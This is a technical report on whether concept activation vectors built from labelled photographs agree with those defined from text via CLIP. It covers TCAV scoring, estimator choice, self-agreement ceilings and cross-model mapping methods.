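# Agreement between text-defined and image-trained concept activation vectors

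## Two ways to define a concept direction, and what it means for them to agree

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside an image-recognition model that represents something people have a word for, such as "striped", "leather" or "enlarged heart". Researchers use CAVs to find out whether a model relies on a concept when it makes a decision. The older way to get a CAV starts from a set of photographs that show stripes and a set of random ones. The newer way starts from the word "striped" and a second model, trained to match pictures with text. Both produce a vector labelled "striped", and the two vectors are sometimes nearly interchangeable. How often they are depends on the concept and on what one means by "the same".

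### Stripes, zebras and a direction

The target model is the model to be explained, in this case a classifier that names the animal or object in a photograph, with "zebra" among its classes. It processes an image in layers, and each layer represents the image as a list of numbers, called features. If a layer has *m* features, every image is a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the feature space of that layer. People often can't interpret a single feature, but they can sometimes interpret a direction through the space, which combines many features.

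Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced CAVs as a way of finding such directions. To find the direction for "striped", for example, the analyst runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the target model, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart by their features. The classifier defines a flat boundary through the feature space, with the striped images mostly on one side. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. The target model doesn't need to have had "striped" as a label, and the collection of photographs can be small. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues gathered 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, which was enough to identify "arms" as the concept that mattered most. We call a vector made this way an image-trained direction.

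The next step is to find out whether the model cares about it. Write $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$ at the chosen layer, $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns those features into a score for class $k$, and $v$ for the CAV, scaled to length one. The concept sensitivity of that class score is

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

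In words: push the image's features a tiny step towards "striped" and see whether the zebra score goes up or down. The right-hand side is the quick way to compute it, as the dot product of the CAV with the gradient, the direction in which the zebra score rises fastest. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") then takes all the images $X_k$ of the class and reports the share with a positive sensitivity:

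$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If the push raises the zebra score on 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Even a random set of images yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues retrained the CAV against fresh random photographs, typically 500 times. They kept the concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5, the value for no effect.

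*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) still uses these two formulas. The second formula ignores the size of each sensitivity, so one barely above zero counts as much as an enormous one. This matters a good deal later in the report. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function that takes size into account.

### How words can stand in for examples

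*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same size. Each training step used 32,768 images with their captions and adjusted both encoders so that each image's vector pointed more nearly the same way as its own caption's vector and less the same way as the other captions' vectors. Images and text therefore share one vector space, and comparing two vectors measures how well "a photo of a zebra" fits a given photograph.

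CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the text vector of each class name and choosing the best match. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) likewise treats prompts as linear probes on image features. Kim and colleagues use the weights of a linear classifier as a CAV, so the text encoder can turn a phrase such as "a striped surface" into the kind of vector that previously required a set of photographs.

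On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP's text-defined classifier reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched ResNet-50, a well-known classifier that had trained on them. Radford and colleagues also compared the text-defined classifier with classifiers trained on CLIP's own image features, and on average it did as well as one trained on four labelled examples per class. They attribute this to text naming the concept directly, whereas a learner given an example image has to guess which of the many things in it is meant.

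The text vector is in CLIP's feature space, but the zebra classifier has its own, so the concept must be transferred between them. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) uses a linear map between the two models' spaces. *LG-CAV* (2024) trains a vector to reproduce CLIP's scores on a common pool of images. Other researchers generate the striped examples with a text-to-image model and then follow Kim and colleagues' method. All of these directions count as text-defined because words are their only concept-specific input.

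### What the words save

Photographs labelled for a concept are harder to get than random ones because somebody has to check and label them. Wenkmann and Garreau note that Broden, a widely used collection of such photographs, has about 50 images per concept on average.

Labelling medical images requires a clinician, which is why Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, built CAVs from text for a chest X-ray model. They treated each of 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as a concept. Training CAVs for the same concepts from images, at Broden's rate of 50 images per concept, would have required 250,000 expert labels. With text, each new concept requires only one sentence once the map between the models exists.

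They also showed a use for directions that are this easy to make. They removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no tube, pacemaker or other support device, so that a model could learn to detect the device instead of the disease. Of the 50 sentences to which the resulting model's collapsed-lung score was most sensitive, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a model trained on the full data. The method detected the flaw they had planted, but this test doesn't show whether directions trained on labelled X-rays of tubes and pacemakers would have pointed the same way.

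Generating the example images also takes little compute. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) generated a set of 200 images for a concept in five to ten minutes on a single graphics card.

### Three things "agree" can mean

Suppose an analyst has both vectors for "striped" in the zebra classifier's feature space, $v$ from photographs and $w$ from words, each of length one.

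Cosine similarity is the usual measure of whether the two directions point the same way. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product $v \cdot w$, which is 1 when the vectors coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

One test of agreement is whether $v$ and $w$ rank images the same way. The analyst scores each image by how far its features lie along $v$, scores it again for $w$, and compares the two orderings. Kim and colleagues sorted images by this kind of score to check what a CAV represented. When they ordered pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes.

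Agreement can also mean that both vectors support the same conclusions about the model. The analyst compares their concept sensitivities or TCAV scores for each class and checks, for example, whether both indicate that the model's zebra predictions depend on stripes. *E-TCAV* (2026) already measures agreement between TCAV scores, but across layers of one network rather than between text-defined and image-trained vectors.

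It would be convenient if the first answer settled the other two. A little algebra shows why it can't. If the cosine between the vectors is $c$, then

$$w = c\,v + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;u$$

where $u$ is some direction at right angles to $v$, whatever the word-based vector contains that the photograph-based one lacks. Put this into the formula for concept sensitivity and it splits the same way:

$$\nabla h_k \cdot w = c\,(\nabla h_k \cdot v) + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\,(\nabla h_k \cdot u)$$

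With a cosine of 0.55, the two weights are 0.55 and about 0.84, so the leftover direction has more weight than the shared one. Its effect depends on the target model. If the model's zebra score does not change along $u$ at all, the two sensitivities have the same sign on every image and the TCAV scores are identical, even though the cosine is only 0.55. If the zebra score changes a lot along $u$, the leftover part outweighs the shared part and the TCAV scores can differ. The same holds for ranking, with the image's features in place of the gradient.

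Two almost identical vectors can also get opposite TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues observe in *TextCAVs* that at the last feature layer, where only a linear step remains before the class scores, the gradient is the same for every image. Every zebra photograph then has the same sensitivity to a given concept vector, so the TCAV score at that layer can only be 0 or 1. Similar vectors get opposite scores when the sensitivity is slightly above zero for one and slightly below for the other.

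Astolfi and colleagues compared CAVs trained on real photographs with CAVs trained on the output of three image generators, using 41 concepts. The average cosine between the two versions was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. But their importance scores for each concept differed by only about 0.04 on average. This score is related to the TCAV score but, unlike the TCAV score, takes size into account.

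The two directions seem to match poorly, and the 0.04 gap between their importance scores doesn't clearly show that they explain the model in the same way, because the scores change very little even when the concept is removed. When Astolfi and colleagues edited the concept out of the class images, the score based on real photographs dropped by 0.031 on average. They conclude that generated images fail to reproduce the explanatory behaviour of real ones.

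### Two directions can agree and both be wrong

Two vectors could agree on all three counts without either one representing "striped". In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary classifier for a concept, say "horse", on features from a ResNet-50, then collected images without a horse that the classifier had wrongly flagged. They trained a second classifier on those mistakes, so it never saw a horse. Across 148 concepts, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time on new images and the ones trained on mistakes were right 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.62. For comparison, CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which turn up in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

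The two vectors evidently share information about the object's surroundings. The CAV for "car" seemed to respond to road and vegetation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared image-trained directions with one another, so their figures do not measure agreement with text-defined directions, but the same concern applies because CLIP learned what "car" means from internet pictures, which also have roads in them. If both vectors partly encode "road", they will have a fairly high cosine similarity, pick out the same photographs and give similar TCAV scores, but the label "car" will be misleading for both.

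Disagreement is no easier to interpret, because it may come from either the photographs or the word. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that a CAV labelled "striped" may also encode "red". The word itself may be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for crane the bird and another for crane the machine, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder cannot distinguish the two meanings from the word alone.

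An outside standard for judging concept directions would help, but one is almost never available. Kim and colleagues created one by writing captions onto pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras and training networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which networks had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. With an ordinary model, the analyst can only check a direction against expectations, and a direction that contradicts them isn't necessarily bad. In the same work, a model that grades diabetic eye disease was sensitive, for the mild grade, to a sign that doctors associate with a more severe one. This was consistent with the model's errors, since it often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.

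This suggests building the image-trained direction first, and more than once from different photographs, because how closely those repeated directions agree sets the scale for judging the later comparisons. The next step is to build the text-defined direction in the same layer of the same target model. It then makes sense to compare the cosines, then the images that each vector picks out, then the TCAV scores, each time against what two unrelated concepts would produce. After that, it makes sense to ask for which kinds of concept the two directions agree, to trace any disagreement to the photographs, the wording or the map between the models, and to decide which vector to keep.

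## Building the image-trained direction and measuring its self-agreement

An image-trained direction for "striped" depends on four choices: the photographs that show stripes, the photographs to contrast them with (the negatives), the layer, and the estimator (the formula that turns the two sets of features into a vector). Analysts who make different choices get different vectors for the same label. The vector also changes somewhat when an analyst keeps the same method and only replaces the photographs with new ones.

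### Photographs, negatives and layer

The concept photographs should vary in everything except the concept. Nicolson and colleagues could arrange this in *Explaining Explainability* by making a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which each image for "red" contained four red objects of assorted shapes and textures. Real photographs are harder to balance. Many of the hedge pictures Nicolson and colleagues used showed a hedge beside a path or road, and the "hedge" direction was among the closest to "sidewalk". Kim, Oh and colleagues describe the same problem with "green" and "grass" in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*. Pictures of grass are mostly green, and pictures collected for "green" often contain grass. They found that an explanation method built on such CAVs rated "grass" as important for images that contained green but no grass.

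The choice of negatives can affect both a classifier's accuracy and the direction of its CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, then built CAVs for the signs that dermatologists look for, with 70 images per concept. With random skin images as negatives, the classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate, little better than guessing. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the CAV for "regular vascular structures" then had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", and a zero or negative cosine with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts had the same negatives, and the pattern disappeared when they returned to random ones. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

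Two directions trained with the same random negatives both reflect any peculiarities of those negatives, which makes unrelated concepts look related. For a comparison with text, it therefore makes sense to draw new random negatives for every direction.

Nicolson and colleagues kept only layers where the concept's classifier was right on at least 90% of held-out images. This rules out layers that barely represent the concept, but the remaining layers can still disagree. In a ResNet-50, the classifier for "striped" was over 96% accurate in every layer they tested. TCAV scores from one late layer suggested that stripes count towards "tiger" and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to stripes. Nicolson and colleagues also scored how well the layers agree, with 1 meaning that all the significant TCAV scores fall on the same side of neutral and 0 meaning an even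 split. The average over 96 concept-class pairs was 0.868, but 13 pairs scored below 0.5.

Part of the reason seems to be that the network represents a concept differently in different layers. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match the "car" vector as strongly as possible, the images for early layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars. The text-defined direction therefore has to be built in the same layer as the image-trained one.

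### One set of images, two directions

The image-trained direction has two common estimators, which usually give different results. The classifier direction is the weight vector of a linear classifier, as in the original method. The mean-difference direction is the average feature vector of the concept images minus that of the negatives.

Suppose the features of each group follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around that group's average, with the same covariance matrix $S$ for both. This matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Let $d$ be the difference between the two averages. The ideal classifier asks how much likelier the features $x$ are in the concept group, with density $p_1$, than in the other group, with density $p_0$. The terms that are quadratic in $x$ are identical for both groups and cancel, which leaves

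$$\log \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = (S^{-1} d) \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

The ideal classifier direction is therefore $S^{-1}d$, while the mean-difference direction is $d$. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ reduces the weight of features that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Take a layer with just two features, where

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}d = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

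The concept raises the first feature by 3 and the second by 1. The first feature is noisier, though, with a standard deviation of 3 against 1, so the classifier gives it a third of the weight of the second. The cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10/9}} = \frac{2}{10/3} = 0.6$$

Both directions come from the same images in the same layer, with no sampling error. When the largest variance in any direction is nine times the smallest, the lowest possible cosine between the two directions is 0.6. When the ratio is a hundred, the cosine can fall to 0.2.

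The mean difference $d$ better describes how the features change when the concept is present, but the classifier direction is better at telling images with the concept from images without it. In the example, the classifier direction has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the mean difference. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.

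Wenkmann and Garreau report that different estimators produced very similar CAVs, which seems to contradict all this. The similarity may arise because most CAV classifiers penalize large weights. In ridge regression, for instance, the penalty works like adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance, so the direction becomes $(S + \lambda I)^{-1}d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 9$, the classifier direction in the example is proportional to $(1/6, 1/10)$, and its cosine with $d$ rises from 0.6 to 0.98. The classifier direction can thus be anything from $S^{-1}d$ to nearly $d$, depending on the strength of the penalty, which many analysts leave at its default.

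### The case for the mean difference

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that analysts who want to know how a model uses a concept should prefer the mean difference. They call anything in the features that is unrelated to the concept label a "distractor", including noise and other concepts. A classifier has to compensate for distractors to separate the groups well, so its weights reflect them as well as the concept. Pahde and colleagues instead predict each feature from the label, rather than the label from the features. With a yes-or-no label, the result is the difference of the means.

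They first compared logistic regression with the mean difference on artificial data with two features, where they had chosen the concept's direction themselves. When they multiplied the concept's feature by 1,000, logistic regression gave that feature a proportionally smaller weight, and the classifier direction turned away from the concept's direction. When they added noise along a slanted line, the classifier direction tilted away from the noise. The mean difference stayed aligned with the concept's direction in both tests.

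Next they tested real networks with concepts they could add or remove. They printed timestamps on some melanoma images, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single body part. They compared the features of an image with and without the concept to get a true direction for that image. On all three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classification network VGG16, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the classifier direction was. The classifier direction separated the images better, as the algebra predicts.

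The choice also affected conclusions about the model. A network trained on the birds has to rely on the body part that defines the class, so its TCAV score for that part should be far from the neutral 0.5. With the mean difference, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Classifier directions gave scores closer to 0.5 in those two networks, but in a third, ResNet18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible. Pahde and colleagues also fine-tuned VGG16 to ignore the timestamps, using each direction to define what it should ignore. Before fine-tuning, a standard attribution method placed 62% of the evidence for the network's predictions on the timestamp. Fine-tuning with the mean difference cut this to 26%, whereas four kinds of classifier direction cut it only to between 54% and 60%.

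The comparison with the true direction favours the mean difference, because averaging "with" minus "without" over many images is itself a difference of means. The true direction is still a reasonable standard for TCAV, which moves the features as if the concept had been added. The bigger limitation is that Pahde and colleagues inserted the concepts themselves, so little else in the picture changed. In ordinary photographs, striped animals often appear with grassland, so the mean difference includes grassland as well as stripes.

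Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier directions for deciding whether an image contains a concept. For a comparison with text, it makes sense to build both kinds of image-trained direction from the same photographs and report the cosine between them. If that cosine is 0.6, no text-defined direction can have a cosine above about 0.89 with both, so a mismatch with one of them may have nothing to do with the text.

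### How far the direction moves when the photographs change

Self-agreement is the average cosine between directions for one concept, built the same way from different images. For $R$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_R$, each of length one, it is

$$s = \frac{1}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

Self-agreement depends heavily on which images change from one build to the next. Nicolson and colleagues built 30 directions per concept, using the same concept photographs but new random negatives each time, which is the usual TCAV procedure. This measures only the noise from the negatives. If most of the striped photographs show red stripes, all 30 directions partly represent red and agree with one another because of it.

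Wenkmann and Garreau studied this noise from the negatives in detail. They held the concept photographs fixed, varied the number of random images $N$ from 10 to 300, and computed 50 CAVs at each size, repeating the whole experiment ten times. As their measure of spread they added up the variance of every component of the vector. They proved that, under mild conditions, this total shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so doubling the random images halves it. Their measurements for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a ResNet-50 broadly follow that rule, but not equally well for every estimator. The curves they fitted imply these reductions in spread:

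| Estimator | Reduction from 10 to 300 random images, earlier layer | Reduction from 10 to 300 random images, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 95% | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 87% |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 37% | 27% |

A pure $1/N$ rule would give 97%. The hinge-loss classifier, the default in the original TCAV software, levels off early, after which more random images hardly help. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the mean difference for a stable direction, partly because it is much faster to compute.

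Random images are cheap, so the noise from the negatives is the easy part to fix. If the concept photographs change as well, the total variance of the mean-difference vector (before scaling to length one) is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of concept photographs, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ are the total variances of the features among concept photographs and random images. Unlimited random images remove the second term and leave the first untouched. With the 50 or so photographs that Broden typically has for a concept, the first term can easily dominate. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept photographs and found that the direction became steadier as it grew. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

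Kim, Oh and colleagues varied both the concept images and the non-concept images. From an earlier explanation method's image collections for 170 concepts, they twice drew 30 images with each concept and 30 without it, then trained a CAV on each draw. The two CAVs for "stripe" had a cosine of 0.73. The researchers report that misalignment was common across the 170 concepts. They then ran the earlier method, which scores how much each concept contributed to a prediction, once with each set of CAVs. The two concept rankings had a very low correlation, even though the predictions were the same.

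This is the most direct published evidence against relying on a single image-trained direction, but it has weaknesses. Kim, Oh and colleagues note that the "stripe" result comes from principal component analysis, which compresses the features to a few main axes, so the cosine in the full space may differ. The rankings may also make the problem look worse than it is, because the method pushes most importance scores towards zero, and the order of many near-zero scores can change almost at random. Kim, Oh and colleagues were also arguing for their own text-based alternative. Still, 30 photographs per concept is common in practice, and the finding fits the variance formula.

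Averaging over several builds removes some of this noise. Nicolson and colleagues mapped how each "striped" CAV in a late ResNet layer weighted different parts of the picture, and found a different patchy pattern for every set of negatives. The average pattern over the CAVs was nearly uniform.

Averaging can't remove an error that every image set shares. Nicolson and colleagues showed this by training a network on each of three versions of the Elements dataset. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, a small association appeared. When all triangles, and only triangles, were red, the cosine similarity between CAVs for the two concepts was close to that between CAVs for the same concept. Measuring self-agreement alone would not have revealed this problem with "red".

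In the version where only triangles could be red, the network also got a high TCAV score for "red" on the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. The network detected striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that had them, so it probably wasn't using colour to find them. The score was high because the "red" vector also partly represented triangles.

### How many images, and why self-agreement sets the ceiling

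Suppose that infinitely many photographs would give the direction $\mu$, of length one. A direction built from a limited set is a mixture of $\mu$ and noise:

$$v_i = \sqrt{s}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-s}\;e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the noise in build $i$, also of length one. In a space with thousands of features, independent noise vectors are usually nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ and to one another. The cosine between two builds is then $s$, the self-agreement, and the cosine between either build and $\mu$ is $\sqrt{s}$.

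Now compare a text-defined direction $w$ with one of these builds. The words know nothing about the noise in a particular set of photographs, so on average

$$w \cdot v_i = \sqrt{s}\,(w \cdot \mu) \leq \sqrt{s}$$

Even a perfect text-defined direction, one equal to $\mu$, would only reach a cosine of $\sqrt{s}$ with the image-trained one. With a self-agreement of 0.73, this ceiling is about 0.85. The same relation can be used to correct a measured cosine for noise. The value of $s$ has to come from builds that share no photographs. If the concept photographs stay the same, $s$ comes out too high, the ceiling looks higher than it is, and noise from the photographs looks like error in the text-defined direction.

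For the mean difference, self-agreement also predicts how many more images are needed. If both image sets grow by a factor $k$, the noise variance falls by the same factor and self-agreement becomes approximately

$$s_k = \frac{k\,s}{1 + (k-1)\,s}$$

If self-agreement is 0.73 with 30 images on each side, the formula gives about 0.82 with 50 images, 0.90 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. The corresponding ceilings are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. These figures only illustrate the formula, since 0.73 is one result for one concept. But they suggest that 30 images are too few for a careful comparison and that 100 to 200 are a reasonable target for a concept like "striped". A concept that varies more from picture to picture will need more.

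An analyst with only 50 photographs can split them into two sets of 25, give each set its own random negatives, and compare the two directions. The result can vary with the split, so it is worth repeating this with perhaps ten random splits and averaging the cosines between halves. Setting $k = 2$ in the formula then estimates the self-agreement of the full set. The hinge-loss results suggest that the formula is less reliable for a classifier direction, so the analyst should check it by building directions from sets of two different sizes. For stable TCAV scores, Wenkmann and Garreau advise instead dividing the random images among many smaller runs and averaging the scores, since the score can stay noisy even when the direction is stable.

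A comparison with text is informative only if the ceiling is well above the mismatched-concept baseline, which is the cosine between directions for different concepts. Suppose the text-defined direction has a cosine of 0.55 with the image-trained one. If self-agreement is 0.36, the ceiling is 0.6, so the text-defined direction matches almost as well as any direction could. If self-agreement is 0.9, the ceiling is 0.95, and noise in the photographs can't explain the gap between 0.55 and 0.95.

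## Building the text-defined direction in the same feature space

To build a text-defined direction, the analyst chooses words for the concept and then transfers it from CLIP's space to the target layer. The two spaces often differ even in their number of dimensions, with 512 in the common ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and 2,048 in the last feature layer of a ResNet-50. Published methods differ in both the wording and the transfer, and the method determines which image-trained direction is a fair comparison.

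### Choosing the words

CLIP learned from captions, and few captions consist of the single word "striped". Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, therefore put the concept into several templates, such as "a photo of a …", and average the resulting text embeddings:

$$t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{text}(\text{template}_k \text{ with the concept filled in})$$

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, the longer version of their work, lists seven default templates, including "a bad photo of the …", "art of the …" and "a … in a video game". These suit objects better than properties, so the researchers used "a photo of something with … texture" for textures and "a swatch of the color …" for colours. For the concept "in a tree", they combined every template with every ImageNet class name and averaged the roughly 7,000 embeddings. Replacing the class names with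 "object" gave similar results.

Averaging over templates reduces what is specific to any one template but keeps what they share, such as describing a picture of something. In classification this shared part is mostly harmless, because it adds about the same amount to every class's score and the best match still scores highest. A single concept direction isn't compared with other classes, so the shared part doesn't cancel out. The directions for "striped" and "wooden" both contain it, which makes the two concepts look more alike than they are.

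Kim, Oh and colleagues remove the common part by subtraction. Their method, CounTEX, defines a concept as the difference between two text embeddings:

$$v_c = \mathrm{text}(\text{"A photo of striped object"}) - \mathrm{text}(\text{"A photo of object"})$$

They then scale $v_c$ to length one. The neutral phrase is the same for every concept, and the other phrase depends on the kind of concept: "object made of …" for a material, "object on …" for a scene, "object containing …" for a part. The subtraction is equally useful with the other methods that start from text embeddings, since it changes only their input vector.

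To check whether wording matters, Kim, Oh and colleagues also repeated their explanations with two other sets of templates, which made changes such as replacing "containing" with "having". The concept rankings had correlations close to 1, and were much steadier than the rankings from different draws of photographs. But using a synonym is a very mild change, like replacing a photograph with another shot of the same zebra. A tougher test would describe stripes in different terms, such as "covered in parallel bands of colour", and compute the cosine between the directions from the two descriptions. The average cosine over several such descriptions is the self-agreement of the text-defined direction. Like self-agreement between photographs, it can't reveal a mistake that every version shares.

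Negative phrases are a poor source of contrast. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations and weights the words in longer phrases unevenly, so "an object without stripes" may end up close to "an object with stripes". *LG-CAV* nevertheless uses descriptions of the form "a photo of this class, not that class" for part of its work.

### Text-to-Concept: from the target model into CLIP's space

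Moayeri and colleagues leave the text where it is and move the images. They run ImageNet photographs through the target model and through CLIP's image encoder, which gives two feature vectors per photograph, $f(x)$ and $y(x)$. They then fit an aligner, a linear map that predicts the second from the first:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left\| W^\top f(x) + b - y(x) \right\|^2$$

$W$ is a matrix with one row per target feature and one column per CLIP feature, and $b$ is a constant offset. With the aligner, the researchers can score any photograph $x$ for "striped" by comparing $W^\top f(x) + b$ with the text embedding $t$.

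This procedure never explicitly produces a vector in the target layer, but it contains one. Writing $z$ for $f(x)$, the dot product of the text with the aligned features is

$$t \cdot (W^\top z + b) = (Wt) \cdot z + t \cdot b$$

The last term is the same for every photograph, so the score depends on the photograph only through its position along $Wt$. That vector has one number per target feature and can serve as a CAV. Moayeri and colleagues replace the plain dot product with cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the aligned features, so their rankings can differ slightly from the rankings along $Wt$.

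The method needs words, CLIP and a large collection of photographs, which don't have to be labeled. When Moayeri and colleagues aligned three models with another image model, either about a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs or the photographs from about a third of its classes were enough.

The aligner can also be trained as a classifier, with the text embeddings of the ImageNet class names as fixed targets. This version needs labels and can discard information that doesn't help distinguish the classes. The original aligner was about 5% less accurate than this version on tasks close to ImageNet, but about 11% more accurate on unrelated tasks, including textures, colours and shapes. Most concepts that people test with CAVs resemble the unrelated tasks, so the original aligner is the better choice for comparing text-defined and image-trained vectors.

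### TextCAVs: from CLIP's space into the target model

In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson and colleagues move the text instead. They train a linear map $h$ from CLIP's space to the target layer and a second one, $g$, in the opposite direction. The reconstruction loss asks that each map turn an image's features in one model into its features in the other:

$$L_{\mathrm{rec}} = \|h(y) - z\|^2 + \|g(z) - y\|^2$$

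Only images can enter this loss, because the target model has no features for a sentence. A cycle loss brings in the text. It penalises any difference between a vector and the result of mapping it to the other space and back:

$$L_{\mathrm{cyc}} = \|h(g(z)) - z\| + \|g(h(y)) - y\| + \|g(h(t)) - t\|$$

After training, the CAV for a phrase is simply $h(t)$, and the analyst takes its dot product with the gradient as usual.

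The last term of the cycle loss keeps $h$ from erasing differences between texts, but it only weakly determines where $h$ maps a text in the target layer. Because $g$ maps 2,048 target features to 512 CLIP features, it discards at least 1,536 directions, and moving $h(t)$ along any of them leaves that term unchanged. The behavior of $h$ along those directions depends on the photographs. Text embeddings lie some distance from image embeddings in CLIP's space (the modality gap), so $h$ has to extrapolate to them.

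A linear map of this kind usually includes an offset, and that can add something unwanted to every concept vector. Let $\bar z$ and $\bar y$ be the average image features in the two models. If $V$ is the matrix inside $h$, and the reconstruction loss alone determines the offset, then

$$h(t) = \bar z + V(t - \bar y)$$

Every TextCAV then contains $\bar z$, the features of an average photograph. At the last feature layer, this adds the same offset to a given class's sensitivity to every concept. Nicolson and colleagues use the method to rank thousands of concepts for one class, and the offset doesn't change that ranking. But it can flip the sign of a sensitivity, and the TCAV score depends only on the sign. Mapping the neutral phrase as well and subtracting the result removes the offset, since $h(t) - h(t_0) = V(t - t_0)$.

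TextCAVs requires images and sentences, which don't need concept labels, and a vision-language model that covers the subject. For ordinary photographs, Nicolson and colleagues trained the maps on 20% of ImageNet with standard CLIP. For chest X-rays, they used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays with their written reports. In both cases they used only the last feature layer and left the others for future work.

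### Why the two maps give different vectors

It would be natural to expect $Wt$ and $h(t)$ to be the same direction reached from opposite ends, but they are generally different. Let $S_z$ and $S_y$ be the covariance matrices of the target features and the CLIP features over the photographs that determine the maps, and let $C$ contain the covariance of each target feature with each CLIP feature. Leaving the cycle loss aside, least squares gives

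$$W = S_z^{-1} C, \qquad V = C S_y^{-1}$$

so the two text-defined directions are

$$Wt = S_z^{-1} C t, \qquad Vt = C S_y^{-1} t$$

Both formulas contain $C$, but $W$ divides out the variation in the target features and $V$ divides out the variation in CLIP's.

The product $Ct$ contains the covariance of each target feature with $t \cdot y$, the score that CLIP gives an image for the text. If that score were a perfect yes-or-no label for stripes, $Ct$ would be a constant multiple of the mean difference $d$, and $S_z^{-1}Ct$ would point the same way as $S^{-1}d$, the ideal classifier direction for separating striped images from others. So $Wt$ is a classifier direction computed from CLIP's scores instead of labels.

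The mapped text is closer to a mean. The map $h$ gives the best linear estimate of an image's target features from its CLIP features. If $t$ were the average CLIP feature of striped photographs, $h(t)$ would approximate the average target feature of those photographs. Subtracting the mapped neutral phrase would then give roughly the mean difference.

A layer with two uncorrelated features, of variance 9 and 1, shows how far apart the results can be. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that CLIP's features are uncorrelated with variance 1, that $t$ has length one, and that CLIP's "striped" score has a correlation of 0.5 with each target feature. The covariances are then $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ and $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and

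$$Vt = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wt = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5/9 \\ 0.5/1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/6 \\ 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their cosine is 0.6, although both come from the same phrase, the same photographs and the same two models.

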